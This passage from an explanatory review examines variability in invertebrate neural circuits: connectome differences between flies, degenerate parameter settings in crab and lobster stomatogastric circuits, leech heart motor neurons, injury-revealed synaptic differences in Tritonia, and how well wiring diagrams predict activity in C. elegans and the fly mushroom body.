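The researchers estimated that 99 percent of hemibrain neurons have a neuron of very similar shape in FlyWire, but cell types were harder to match. Earlier work had sorted the hemibrain's neurons into 5,235 types by shape, and the team could unambiguously find only 56 percent of these in the second fly. They recovered another 13 percent by merging or splitting types, but could not reliably find the remaining 32 percent. Most of the missing types were probably based on distinctions that held in one brain but not in flies generally.

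The team therefore proposed that neurons belong to one type if each of them has closer matches among a set of neurons in another brain than anywhere in its own. By this definition, a type must recur in more than one brain. That is sensible for building a catalogue, but it affects the comparison of wiring, because the team compared edges only between types they had matched. The neurons in those types account for a little under half of the edges in FlyWire's central brain, and they may well be more alike from brain to brain than the rest.

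Among these types, 53 percent of the hemibrain's edges also appeared in FlyWire, and about 60 percent of the edges on one side of the FlyWire brain also appeared on the other. Edges with more synapses were much more likely to recur. An edge with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42 percent chance of appearing in a given FlyWire hemisphere and only a 16 percent chance of appearing in both. An edge with more than ten synapses in any hemisphere had an over 90 percent chance of appearing in the other two.

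The researchers concluded that over half of the wiring graph is a "snowflake", meaning that it is peculiar to one brain. They also concluded that the core of the wiring is highly conserved. Both can be true because most edges are weak while most synapses belong to strong edges. A made-up example with 20 edges in one fly shows how:

| Edges in fly 1 | Number of edges | Synapses in each | Total synapses | Edges also in fly 2 |
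|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 35, 20 and 15 | 70 | 3 |
| Weak, recurring | 6 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| Weak, not recurring | 11 | 1 in ten edges, 2 in one | 12 | 0 |
| All | 20 | | 100 | 9 |

Eleven of the 20 edges (55 percent) are missing from the second fly, but they contain only 12 of the 100 synapses. The three strong edges, 15 percent of all edges, contain 70 percent of the synapses.

In the real data, the share of edges that count as strong depends on the definition. Edges with more than ten synapses made up 16 percent of all edges and held about 79 percent of synapses. The team also measured each edge as a share of its target's total input, to allow for one map being more complete than the other. Edges that supplied at least 0.9 percent of that input made up 7 percent of all edges and held 54 percent of synapses. The team summarised the strong edges as 7 to 16 percent of edges and 50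 to 70 percent of synapses, although its own upper figure for synapses is nearer 80. The "over half" for edges that do not recur is also approximate. If 53 percent of the hemibrain's edges appear in FlyWire, only 47 percent are missing, so the larger figure must use a stricter standard of recurrence.

These figures suggest how far a circuit diagram pooled from different flies can be trusted. If a diagram has 20 strong edges, each with a 90 percent chance of being present in any one fly, then on average two of them will be missing from the next fly examined. If each of the 20 edges were a single synapse instead, most would be missing.

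An edge found in two flies can also have a very different number of synapses in each. Edges with 30 synapses in the hemibrain had 29 on average in FlyWire, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13, and one in 20 had only one or two. Two flies are therefore more alike in which strong connections they have than in how many synapses those connections contain.

### Errors, individual differences and a doubled cell type

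To estimate how much of the variation was error, the fly team simulated the mapping process. They started with a hypothetical complete brain based on the FlyWire data, removed synapses at random to match the known gaps, and added and deleted others at the known rates of detection error. They repeated this many times to measure how much the weight of each edge would vary from error alone.

Error could account for about 65 percent of the observed differences in weight between the left and right sides of FlyWire, and close to 100 percent for weak edges. One edge, for instance, had 30 synapses on the left and 23 on the right, a difference within the range of error. The team advises against treating differences of 30 percent or less as meaningful. The "snowflake" conclusion is therefore less secure than it sounds, because the edges that fail to recur are mostly weak, and real variation is hardest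 to tell from error in weak edges.

Some differences are too large for this explanation. The neuron DNp42 receives 34 synapses from another neuron, PLP146, on the right side of the FlyWire brain, but none on the left side or in the hemibrain. The researchers think this may be an accident of development.

The two sides of one brain are useful as extra samples, but they can mislead. Schlegel and colleagues had found that wiring in two parts of the smell system differed about as much between the sides of one brain as between two brains. There was an exception in the later comparison among the Kenyon cells, whose input from smell neurons is largely random. One type was almost twice as numerous on each side of the FlyWire brain as in the hemibrain. Researchers who had compared only the two sides of the FlyWire brain would have thought the number was fixed.

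The wiring seems to compensate for the extra cells. Each cell of this type received input from about six kinds of smell neuron in FlyWire and about nine in the hemibrain, but as a group the cells received about the same share of the smell neurons' output in both flies. The cause of the difference in cell number is unknown, though the team notes that a protein shortage during larval life can increase it.

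### Comparing males and females

In 2025, two studies extended the comparisons to males and to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Stürner, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons*, examined the neurons that run through the neck between the brain and nerve cord. They used maps of one female's brain, another female's nerve cord and a male's nerve cord, and matched 92 to 99 percent of these neurons, depending on the class and the map.

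Stürner and colleagues compared the connections of DNa02, a neuron that makes a walking fly turn, in male and female nerve cords. Its strongest partners were the same types in both, but the connections had fewer than half as many synapses in the female. The team attributed this mainly to the female map, in which fewer synapses had been linked to neurons. When they measured each connection as a share of the partner's total input, the difference shrank but did not disappear. They also searched the female for 142 types of neuron that help control the male's legs and found all but three.

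A neuron in one fly may have no match in another because it is specific to one sex or peculiar to that fly, or because of a mistake in the map. Stürner and colleagues treated a neuron as potentially sex-specific if it was well reconstructed and present on both sides of one nerve cord but absent from the other. This rule excludes many accidental mismatches, but not individual differences that affect both sides, such as the difference in Kenyon cells between two females.

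*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) mapped the entire central nervous system of a male and compared its brain with the two female brains. It found 7,205 cell types with the same form in both sexes, 114 that differed in form, 262 found only in the male and 69 found only in females. Genetic evidence suggests that most of these differences are due to sex. In the central brain, 89 percent of the male-specific neurons appeared to express *fruitless* or *doublesex*, genes that control the sexual development of neurons, compared with 6.4 percent of the neurons common to both sexes.

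One visual neuron was present on both sides of the FlyWire female but missing from the side of the male that researchers mapped first. It could have been mistaken for a female-specific cell, but they then mapped the male's other side and found it there. Berg and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 percent of neurons on each side are missing by accident in this way. If accidents on the two sides are independent, fewer than one neuron in 10,000 would be missing from both.

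Comparing connections was harder than comparing cells. The male and female maps together contained 3.74 million edges between cell types. Berg and colleagues discarded the weak ones, leaving 721,000, about a fifth. They then looked for edges whose weight differed more between the flies than between the two sides of one fly. They found about 72,000 such edges between types that looked the same in both sexes, roughly twice as many as among types that looked different.

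Experts reviewed the 500 types that appeared most often among those 72,000 edges and traced most of the apparent differences to errors in the maps or inconsistent type definitions. The team therefore excluded all 72,000 edges from its count of sex differences. This was cautious for a study of sex, but it probably also discarded some real differences between individual flies. Berg and colleagues concluded that simply comparing two raw wiring graphs is unlikely to reveal biological differences.

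### An easily recognised neuron with variable branches

In all these studies, researchers could match neurons even though some of their connections differed. The wiring of TC-LN, a neuron in the fly's smell system, varies much more. TC-LN is an inhibitory neuron, with one on each side of the brain, whose branches spread among the glomeruli, the 55 small compartments that each handle one channel of smell information. In *Mating-driven variability in olfactory local interneuron wiring*, Chou, Yang and colleagues (2022) found a genetic method that often makes TC-LN the only neuron of its kind to glow, so they could examine it under a light microscope in far more flies than anyone could map with an electron microscope.

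They examined 3,300 of these cells. Each had branches in six to 24 glomeruli. Among 2,764 cells from flies of one genetic strain, they counted 609 different combinations of glomeruli.

Every TC-LN cell entered the same six glomeruli, and more than 95 percent entered three others. These nine glomeruli identify the neuron. Nine more received branches in 10 to 84 percent of cells. Researchers who find TC-LN in a new fly can therefore predict about nine of the glomeruli it enters, but can give only probabilities for the others.

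Some of the variation was already present when flies emerged as adults, which suggests that chance in development contributes to it. The two TC-LNs in one fly were more alike than those of different flies, so something shared by both sides matters too. Sex and experience may be such shared factors. The neuron entered the VL2a glomerulus, which handles food odours, in 35 percent of females and 9 percent of males, and more often in mated females than in virgins.

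This variation may affect behaviour. When Chou and colleagues kept flies in constant light, females with a branch in VL2a fed more often than those without one. The team thinks the branch increases feeding, but their evidence is only a correlation. In the one TC-LN whose synapses they examined in detail, the branch in VL2a received input from smell neurons and sent very little output to the glomerulus's main cells.

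### Small samples and the limits of synapse counts

TC-LN also shows how little one can learn about variation from a few brains. If 35 percent of females have the branch in VL2a, three independent hemispheres would all agree about one time in three:

$$0.35^3 + 0.65^3 \approx 0.32.$$

In most of these cases, all three would lack the branch, and researchers would have no reason to suspect that it exists in other flies. The hemibrain and FlyWire supply three hemispheres, but two of them come from the same fly, so chance agreement is even more likely. An electron-microscope study can therefore show that a connection varies, but agreement among two or three animals is weak evidence that the connection is universal.

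The maps also leave out some kinds of connection. Witvliet and colleagues excluded gap junctions, the channels through which electrical signals pass directly between cells, because these were not reliably visible in their samples. Two worms with identical chemical synapses could still have different gap junctions.

The number of synapses is also only a rough guide to how strongly one neuron affects another. In the worms, classifying connections by synapse size gave much the same result as counting synapses, but size is also a measure of anatomy, not of effect. The fly researchers who set the ten-synapse threshold assumed that connections important to brain function should recur in every brain. They acknowledged that very little evidence links the number of synapses to their effect, and that weaker connections might still contribute.

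Neurons with the same wiring can also behave differently. Berg and colleagues found no difference between male and female flies in the wiring of LHPV6q1, a neuron known to fire spontaneously at different rates in the two sexes.

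## Same neurons and connections, different physiological settings

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each synapse is or how many ion channels of each kind a neuron has, although both help determine when the neuron fires. In crabs, these quantities differ several-fold between animals with the same identified neurons, the same wiring diagram and similar rhythms. Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that different parameters or structures produce the same output.

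### The stomatogastric ganglion

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. *When complex neuronal structures may not matter* reports that in the crab *Cancer borealis* it has 26 or 27 neurons of 14 identified types. Researchers identify its gastric mill (GM) neurons by matching spikes recorded inside a cell to spikes on a nerve that carries GM axons. This method doesn't depend on the cell's conductances or synaptic strengths, so researchers can compare those properties across crabs without circularity.

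The pyloric rhythm, one of the ganglion's rhythms, moves the rear part of the stomach. In the lobster *Homarus americanus* it repeats about every 1.5 seconds. In each cycle, the two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons burst first, then the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron, then the five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons. Electrical connections join the PD neurons to a cell called the anterior burster (AB), and together these cells set the pace. They inhibit LP and PY, which rebound and burst when the inhibition stops. LP rebounds sooner, so it bursts before PY.

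The conductance of a set of channels is how easily current flows through them. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) measured three potassium conductances in an identified neuron, the inferior cardiac neuron, across 22 crab preparations. The largest value of each conductance was about three to four times the smallest. *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior* (Alonso and Marder, 2019) cites other measurements in which components of the same identified neuron varied two- to six-fold.

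These recordings don't show how much the differences matter. The rhythm may hardly depend on these conductances, or a high value of one may make up for a low value of another. To find out, a modeller can set every conductance and synapse in a simulated ganglion, which an experimenter can't do in a living one.

### Twenty million model circuits

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated every combination of a chosen range of settings and counted how many produced a lobster's rhythm.

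They reduced the circuit to three model cells, with one pacemaker cell standing for AB and the PD neurons together, one cell for LP and one for all the PY neurons. They took these cells from an earlier database of almost 1.7 million simulated neurons, which had the same kinds of ion channel in different amounts. The pacemaker had to burst by itself every one to two seconds. The LP cell had to rebound within a quarter of a second after weak inhibition, and the PY cell had to rebound after 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. They picked five pacemakers, five LPs and six PYs from the cells that qualified, making the selection as varied as possible.

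Seven synapses connect the three cells. Four of them could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS, a unit of conductance). The other three, which are the synapses onto PY, could also have a strength of 1 nS. At 0 the synapse is absent, and at 100 it holds the receiving cell almost completely under its control. The number of circuits was therefore

$$5 \times 5 \times 6 \times 5^4 \times 6^3 = 20{,}250{,}000.$$

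The simulations took several months on a cluster of computers. Prinz and colleagues then tested the circuits in two stages. In the first, they classed a circuit as "pyloric-like" if, in every cycle, the pacemaker stopped bursting before LP started, LP started before PY started, and LP stopped before PY stopped.

The second stage compared 15 features of the rhythm with recordings from 99 lobsters. The features included the lengths of the cycle, the bursts and the gaps between bursts. Each feature had to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. For instance, the cycle had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds, and LP had to start firing between 43 and 64 percent of the way through it.

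| Circuits | Number | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Correct order of bursts | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 452,516 successful circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses occurred at every strength from absent to maximal. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1 percent of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real lobsters.

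For a much stricter comparison, Prinz and colleagues then picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit from the successful ones and looked for others that matched each within 10 percent on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, and in each group most of the synapses still varied over the full range.

Some successful model circuits had synapses set to zero strength, so even the wiring diagram could vary without disrupting the rhythm. But a synapse that looks unnecessary in the model may still be useful in a lobster. Prinz and colleagues point out that such synapses can keep the rhythm regular when the neurons are chaotic on their own, whereas all of their model neurons were regular.

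### How far the result applies to real lobsters

The figure of 2.2 percent is little guide to real lobsters, because it depends on which neurons and strengths the modellers chose to include. The tests also covered only one condition. Real pyloric circuits must work under many modulators, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that this might rule out many of their solutions.

In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues challenged the conclusion that real circuits vary so widely, and questioned whether databases of models are suited to the problem. One of them was Allen Selverston, and Bullock had cited his frustration with this same ganglion. Their objection is fair, since a database can show that a circuit would work with certain settings but not that any lobster has them. The conductance measurements are better evidence that real animals differ, although they cover only a few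 quantities at a time.

Later modelling suggests that the result doesn't depend on the particular grid of values. The circuits in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) all started and ended their bursts in the same order, with similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 percent of the values allowed. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) developed a more general way to search. They trained an artificial network on simulations to estimate how probable each combination of parameters is, given a recording. For the pyloric circuit, they could vary the conductances inside the neurons as well as the synapses, whereas Prinz and colleagues could choose from only 16 ready-made neurons.

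A circuit has far more adjustable quantities than its rhythm has measurable features (*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, 2022), so many settings will produce the same rhythm.

### Why an average of working circuits may not work

Degeneracy causes trouble for researchers who pool measurements, even when they identify every cell correctly. Suppose a circuit has two conductances, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and works only if

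$$3 < g_1g_2 < 5.$$

If a circuit works only when two of its physiological settings have a product of 4, it works in an animal with the values (1, 4) and in another with (4, 1). But the averages are (2.5, 2.5), whose product is 6.25, so a model built from them fails. Measuring more precisely doesn't help, because the measurements were already correct.

Pooling is a bigger problem if the experimenter measures $g_1$ in some animals and $g_2$ in others, because the results then show that each conductance can be 1 or 4 but not which values go together. Two of the four possible pairs, (1, 1) and (4, 4), don't work because their products are 1 and 16. The experimenter has to measure both conductances in the same animal to discover the rule.

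Golowasch and colleagues demonstrated this problem with averaging in a more realistic model. They built 2,000 model neurons with random amounts of five conductances and found 164 that fired a single spike at the peak of each slow wave of voltage. They treated these as if they were the same identified neuron recorded in 164 animals. When they built a new neuron from the average conductances, it fired three spikes per wave instead of one.

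A second spike requires a large sodium conductance to start it and a large potassium conductance to reset the cell after the first. A neuron in which either conductance is small fires only once. The single-spike neurons therefore form an L on a graph of one conductance against the other, and their average falls in the empty space between the arms. Even among 500 further neurons with values within one standard deviation of the average, only 28 percent fired single spikes.

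Averaging did work for the neurons that fired several spikes per wave, but the average and spread of each conductance don't show when it will fail. Golowasch and colleagues suggest that when modellers adjust parameters by hand to make a model work, they may sometimes be correcting for averaging rather than for measurement errors. Averaging may also have contributed to the failure of the rested *Tritonia* model, which combined averages and medians from different slugs.

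### Six leeches and one set of membrane conductances

Work on the leech heartbeat suggests that some of these quantities could be the same in every animal. A leech has two tubular hearts, one on each side. One contracts in a wave from rear to front while the other contracts almost all at once, and they swap roles every 20 to 40 beats. Günay and colleagues modelled the motor neurons in segments 8 and 12, which receive inhibition from the same four interneurons. For each of six leeches, they had recordings of the interneurons' spikes, the motor neurons' responses and the strengths of the synapses between them.

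The pattern of input strengths differed from leech to leech. For instance, the strongest input to the segment 8 neuron came from the interneuron in segment 4 in some leeches and from the one in segment 6 in others. The team fed each leech's recorded spikes into the model and checked 18 features of the output, including the delay between the two motor neurons.

With each synapse set to its measured average strength, the model failed to match the leeches. For one leech, the team tried 12,061 combinations of the other settings, and none matched every feature. They then let each synapse's strength differ from its measured average by up to one standard deviation. With these adjustments, the model matched all six leeches using the same membrane conductances each time.

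Günay and colleagues conclude that membrane conductances need not vary between animals. This only partly answers the crab results, because nobody measured these six leeches' conductances, which may have varied anyway. The adjusted synaptic strengths are also uncertain. In the model, leeches with a longer delay between the motor neurons needed a more uneven pattern of strengths, but the measured strengths showed almost no such trend. The team suggests that small measurement errors could have upset the balance between inputs, or that some synapses produce responses of two typical sizes, so that the average matches neither.

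The membrane conductances still mattered. When the team held the adjusted synapses fixed and varied the conductances, only 1 to 13 percent of the combinations worked, depending on the leech. They found 122 working combinations for the leech that was hardest to match and tried them in the other five, where 28 to 85 percent also worked. The leech model is therefore also degenerate, but its solutions overlap enough that several animals could share one.

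A study of the pyloric circuit seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) built 100 models with different parameters and similar outputs, then altered each one. Changing the synapses disturbed the rhythm less than changing the neurons' own conductances.

The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. The leech study looked for the source of small differences in timing between healthy animals, while the pyloric study tested how much change a rhythm can survive. The circuits also differ, because the leech motor neurons follow a rhythm that other cells generate, so their inputs dominate their timing. The pyloric model includes the pacemaker, which has to keep bursting or the rhythm stops. Neither study supports a general rule that synapses matter more than membranes,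 or the reverse.

### A difference that appears only after an injury

In *Tritonia*, the strength of inhibition from C2 to VSI helps determine whether a slug still swims after the nerve tract between its pedal ganglia is cut. In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) cut this tract in 11 slugs and performed a sham operation on 11 others.

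The loss of swimming that Tamvacakis and colleagues describe ranged from slight to complete. The slugs swam similarly before surgery. Two hours after the cut, one no longer swam at all, while another made five body bends when its uncut partner made six. Relative to the average, the spread in the number of bends tripled in the cut slugs and barely changed in the uncut slugs.

The inhibition matters after a cut because VSI's axon runs through the tract, and spikes can start at either end of the axon, in one pedal ganglion or the other. C2 synapses onto VSI at both ends, but in most slugs it excites VSI mainly at the far end, and the spikes travel back to the cell body. The cut removes this route and leaves only the near end. There, C2's direct synapse excites VSI slightly and then inhibits it, while other neurons that C2 recruits excite VSI. VSI keeps firing and the slug can swim if the inhibition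 is weak, but strong inhibition silences VSI and ends the swim early.

Sakurai and colleagues measured the inhibition in 26 isolated brains and found that its strength accounted for 44 percent of the variation in how many VSI bursts each brain lost. The correlation is substantial, but more than half of the variation had other sources.

To test whether the synapse was a cause, they used a technique called dynamic clamp. A computer monitors C2, calculates the current that a synapse of a chosen strength would produce, and injects it into VSI. While the tract was intact, extra inhibition did not change the number of bursts. After the tract was blocked, the number was about 25 percent below normal, and extra inhibition lowered it to about 58 percent below normal. When the computer cancelled the natural inhibition instead, the injured brains produced close to the normal number.

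However, cancelling the inhibition in uninjured brains lengthened the swim in six of nine cases, so the synapse has some influence on normal swimming. Slugs can have more inhibition than usual without any effect on the swim, but having much less may change it.

The team could also partly predict the damage before the injury. Brains whose VSI spikes all started at the near end lost fewer bursts than brains whose spikes all started at the far end, but only five brains were in the first group.

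*Recruitment of Polysynaptic Connections Underlies Functional Recovery of a Neural Circuit* (2016) found that recovery depended instead on how many neurons the slugs' brains recruited from outside the known swim circuit. A diagram of C2, the DSIs and VSI may be enough to explain the normal swim and the initial damage, but it leaves out cells that an injured slug needs to recover.

### Whether variable quantities matter less

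The branches of the crab's GM neurons fit Bullock's rule that what varies between specimens is less important. Their total length and number of branch points vary between animals by about 40 percent of the average. But when researchers activated receptors at different places on one neuron, the voltage at which the response reversed differed by only about 4 percent, because signals weaken little along the branches.

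Lamb and Calabrese (2013), in *Correlated Conductance Parameters in Leech Heart Motor Neurons Contribute to Motor Pattern Formation*, point out that a quantity such as a conductance may vary widely either because it hardly affects the neuron or because other quantities change with it and keep the neuron's activity the same. They generated a population of model motor neurons that all fired appropriately and found strong correlations between many of the conductances. Conductances that rose together had opposite effects on firing, while a pair in which one rose as the other fell had similar effects, so one could replace the other.

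Bullock's rule fails for quantities that compensate in this way. In the earlier example with two conductances, each ranges from 1 to 4 among working animals and so looks unimportant. But in an animal whose conductances are 1 and 4, raising the first to 4 gives a product of 16, and the circuit stops working. The range of a quantity among healthy animals doesn't show what would happen if that quantity alone changed.

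The *Tritonia* synapse raises a separate difficulty, because its importance depends on the circumstances. Bullock's rule is nearly right about the synapse during normal swimming, but its strength is one of the most important quantities in the circuit when the animal swims after a cut. Natural conditions, as well as laboratory injuries, can reveal hidden differences. Sakurai and colleagues cite work on crabs whose stomach neurons behaved alike at ordinary temperatures but differently in extreme heat. Alonso and Marder found similar hidden differences in six model neurons that burst in much the same way, although their conductances differed by as much as threefold. When they gradually removed one type of channel, the models could respond very differently.

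The pyloric database gives some support to the opposite inference, that a quantity which stays constant is important. The synapse from LP to PY was the only one that stayed within a narrow range across successful circuits, and Prinz and colleagues identified it as critical to the rhythm. Bullock's rule is therefore a reasonable way to choose what to study first, but a poor reason to leave something out of a model.

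### Differences between animals and changes within one

Researchers could find these differences only because they knew which cell they were recording. Sakurai and colleagues could recognize C2 and VSI by features other than their connections, so an unusually strong synapse didn't make them doubt that they had the right neuron. In a mouse's cortex, no cell has an exact counterpart in another mouse, so two different synaptic strengths might come from two different kinds of cell.

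Identification also lets researchers return to the same cell later, which can reveal that some apparent differences between animals are changes over time. For example, serotonin strengthened VSI's output synapses in some *Tritonia* brains and weakened them in others. Tamvacakis and colleagues report that this remained a mystery for almost six years.

The effect of a DSI on VSI's synapses depended on VSI's own recent activity. A few seconds of firing at a modest rate can temporarily double the strength of these synapses. If a DSI releases serotonin during that period, the synapses return to their ordinary strength. If it releases serotonin a few seconds before VSI fires, they briefly become stronger, whatever state they were in. The same slug could therefore show either effect. Bullock had made a similar point about behaviour, writing that unexplained variation is "strong evidence for unknown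 modulating factors".

Serotonin also helps explain why the related slug *Pleurobranchaea* swims on some days and not on others. It strengthens the synapses made by the slug's counterpart of C2, but only in brains that are producing the swimming rhythm. Researchers found active genes for two kinds of serotonin receptor in this neuron when they removed it from slugs that had swum that day, but detected none when the slugs had not swum. In *Tritonia*, which swims reliably, C2 always had active genes for both.

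Tamvacakis and colleagues infer that the activity of these genes rises and falls within each animal, as its swimming does. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because researchers can remove a neuron only once, so they had to compare different slugs. They also don't know what would make the genes' activity fluctuate.

The variation in the synapse from C2 to VSI could have a similar explanation. Sakurai and colleagues don't know whether it comes from the slugs' past experience, drift in the synapse over time, or genetic differences between animals caught in the wild. If the synapse drifts, a slug that would be unable to swim after a cut this week might still be able to swim after the same cut next week.

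## Cases that test whether identified neurons are necessary or sufficient

Some animals have identified neurons and others do not, so comparing them provides a natural test of whether such neurons are necessary or sufficient for explaining a circuit. If identified neurons were sufficient, researchers would understand every circuit whose cells and connections they had listed. Explaining a circuit whose cells have no counterparts in other individuals of the species would show that identified neurons are not necessary.

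### The lobster's stomach ganglion

By 1980, researchers had identified nearly all of the 30 neurons in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion and most of their connections. Even so, Selverston doubted in *Are central pattern generators understandable?* (1980) that existing techniques would ever let researchers fully understand any but the simplest pattern generators.

Bullock cited this article as an example of frustration with the ganglion, but in his own summary Selverston wrote that the chief obstacle was that researchers could not identify and characterise all the interneurons in a typical pattern generator. To that extent, he wanted more identified neurons and was not questioning their value.

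Selverston's other reasons apply even where the list of cells is complete. Researchers described the parts of a circuit but had no theory beyond models that imitated its output. Their data were rarely detailed enough to test a specific model, so they made up explanations to fit each case, and most of these turned out to be wrong. He wanted them to identify every cell and specify every connection, which a wiring diagram covers, and then to go beyond the diagram by analysing how the synapses behave when their effects do not simply add up.

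He may have been too pessimistic about models. *Pattern generation in the lobster (Panulirus) stomatogastric ganglion. II. Pyloric network simulation* (1979) simulated the three main cell types of the pyloric circuit, using settings taken mostly from measurements rather than tuned to produce the right output. On its first run, the model produced the bursts in the correct order, the gap between the PD and LP bursts, and a large PY burst that an earlier model had not reproduced properly. This was a real success, but researchers later found that hundreds of thousands of different model circuits produce a similar rhythm, so a good match is weak evidence for any particular settings.

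The journal published replies alongside Selverston's article, including *Central pattern generators can be understood* by Getting, who had worked out the *Tritonia* swim circuit. According to Frost and Katz, Getting later addressed researchers' frustration that circuits in different species had so little in common. The pyloric rhythm, for example, unlike the *Tritonia* rhythm, depends on cells that burst by themselves. Getting suggested looking for similarities among the circuits' "building blocks", meaning the kinds of synaptic interaction and excitability that they use. Two species might both use a cell that fires only after a delay, for instance, even if they connect it differently.

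Progress was slow, and in 2005 Marder, Bucher and colleagues still described neuroscientists' understanding of how cellular mechanisms produce circuit function as "rudimentary" in *Invertebrate Central Pattern Generation Moves along*. Selverston was more positive in his 2010 review, *Invertebrate central pattern generator circuits*. He thought researchers knew a reasonable number of these circuits well enough to explain how they work, but he found only a few general principles, because each circuit had evolved to suit its own species' movements.

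The ganglion had the same neurons in 2010 as in 1980, but researchers had learned much more about its ion channels, synapses and modulators, and had better models to combine this knowledge. Identifying the neurons made that work possible but did not by itself explain how the circuit worked.

### The worm with a name for every neuron

*C. elegans* provides a stronger test because researchers have named all 302 of its neurons and mapped the synapses between them, although many of the weaker connections vary from worm to worm. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes wiring diagrams as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system, but notes that they might not be sufficient.

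Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals by activating neurons in the worm's head one at a time. The neurons contained a light-sensitive protein, so the team could switch one on with a beam of light. A second protein glowed more brightly when calcium rose inside a cell, which happens when the cell is active. After each activation, the team recorded which other neurons responded, how strongly and how quickly, and whether their activity rose or fell.

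Randi and colleagues measured 23,433 pairs of neurons this way, counting each direction separately, or about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They pooled results from more than 100 worms, much as researchers using electrodes had done with sea slugs.

The measured signals differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. Some responses between unconnected cells may pass through other neurons, so this difference does not mean that the anatomical map is wrong. But Randi and colleagues also tested mutant worms and found that some of the difference came from signals that bypass synapses. Kramer and Flavell (2024), in *Building and integrating brain-wide maps of nervous system function in invertebrates*, note that many of the fast responses depended on dense-core vesicles, the packets in which neurons store neuropeptides. A neuropeptide is a small protein-like molecule that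 can drift to any nearby cell with a suitable receptor, so an electron microscope cannot show where its signal goes.

Researchers can map these chemical signals, but the map has the same weakness as a wiring diagram. They tested over 55,000 combinations of neuropeptide and receptor and found 461 new ones that work. By checking which neurons make each molecule, they built a map with more than ten times as many connections as the synaptic one, but most of these are only possible connections. For example, several kinds of neuron make the neuropeptide FLP-1, and many cells have a receptor for it called DMSR-7. Yet when worms avoid harmful bacteria after an infection, the signal that matters passes from the neuron AVK to the neurons RIM and RIC, a route nobody could have picked out from the map alone.

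Still, the wiring predicts some of the worm's activity. Kramer and Flavell report that connected neurons are more likely than others to be active together, especially if gap junctions join them. They also describe a set of neurons, the same in each worm, that respond to different aspects of behaviour when the animal's internal state changes, and a fixed wiring diagram cannot show that state.

Researchers have since built models that combine the wiring with recordings. The model in *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* predicts each neuron's activity from the recent activity of the neurons that synapse onto it. The wiring map determines which neurons can influence which, and the rest of the model comes from recordings of living worms. The researchers then activated the neuron AVE in the simulation and measured the effect on AVA. They started from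 five different moments in a real recording because the model's response depends on its starting state. Each time, they subtracted the result of a control run because the worm's brain is active even without stimulation.

*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a smaller core of neurons involved in forward and backward movement. The researchers stimulated each model neuron in turn and compared the results with Randi and colleagues' measurements for the same cells. Without stimulation, the model settled into a state that favoured forward movement, as real worms do. Such models are a good way to use the connectome, but they also need data on activity, so they do not show that a connectome is sufficient.

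Wiring has been more useful for predicting some pathways in the fruit fly. Kramer and Flavell describe a model that used only the fly's connectome and the likely transmitter of each neuron. It identified neurons that nobody had linked to the response to water, and activating them in real flies changed how much the flies drank. Another model combined the wiring of the fly's optic lobe with deep learning and accurately predicted the responses of known visual neurons. This approach may suit sensory pathways because they rely largely on fast synapses. Kramer and Flavell note that these models still lack, among other things, data on electrical connections, modulation and the behaviour of receptors.

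### Random wiring in the fly's mushroom body

The fly also has a circuit that researchers can partly explain without matching its cells between individuals. The mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, has about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. Each receives input from around seven of the projection neurons that carry smell information from the glomeruli.

Caron, Ruta and colleagues (2013), in *Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body*, traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells back to their glomeruli. Some glomeruli supplied more inputs than others, but the team found no other pattern in which inputs each cell combined, so knowing six of a cell's inputs would not help predict the seventh. They looked for patterns based on the odours each glomerulus responds to, its position and the type of Kenyon cell.

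A researcher therefore cannot predict which Kenyon cells will respond to an odour in a new fly, but can predict how many will respond and how well the fly could tell two odours apart. Suppose that there are 50 equally common glomeruli, that an odour activates ten of them, and that a Kenyon cell fires if at least four of its seven inputs are active. If the inputs are independent, the chance that a given cell fires is

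$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{7-k} \approx 0.033.$$

On average, about 67 of 2,000 cells would fire, and the number would be between 51 and 83 in about 95 percent of flies. The set of cells would differ from fly to fly, but its size would be similar.

The calculation also shows that the wiring makes odours easier to tell apart. If a second odour activates ten glomeruli and shares five with the first, only about 12 Kenyon cells would respond to both. The odours overlap by half in the glomeruli but by only about 18 percent in the Kenyon cells. This holds for almost any random wiring with these numbers.

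The fly can learn from such a code because the code's meaning does not have to be fixed in advance. When an odour comes with a reward or punishment, dopamine neurons change the connections between whichever Kenyon cells are active and the mushroom body's output neurons.

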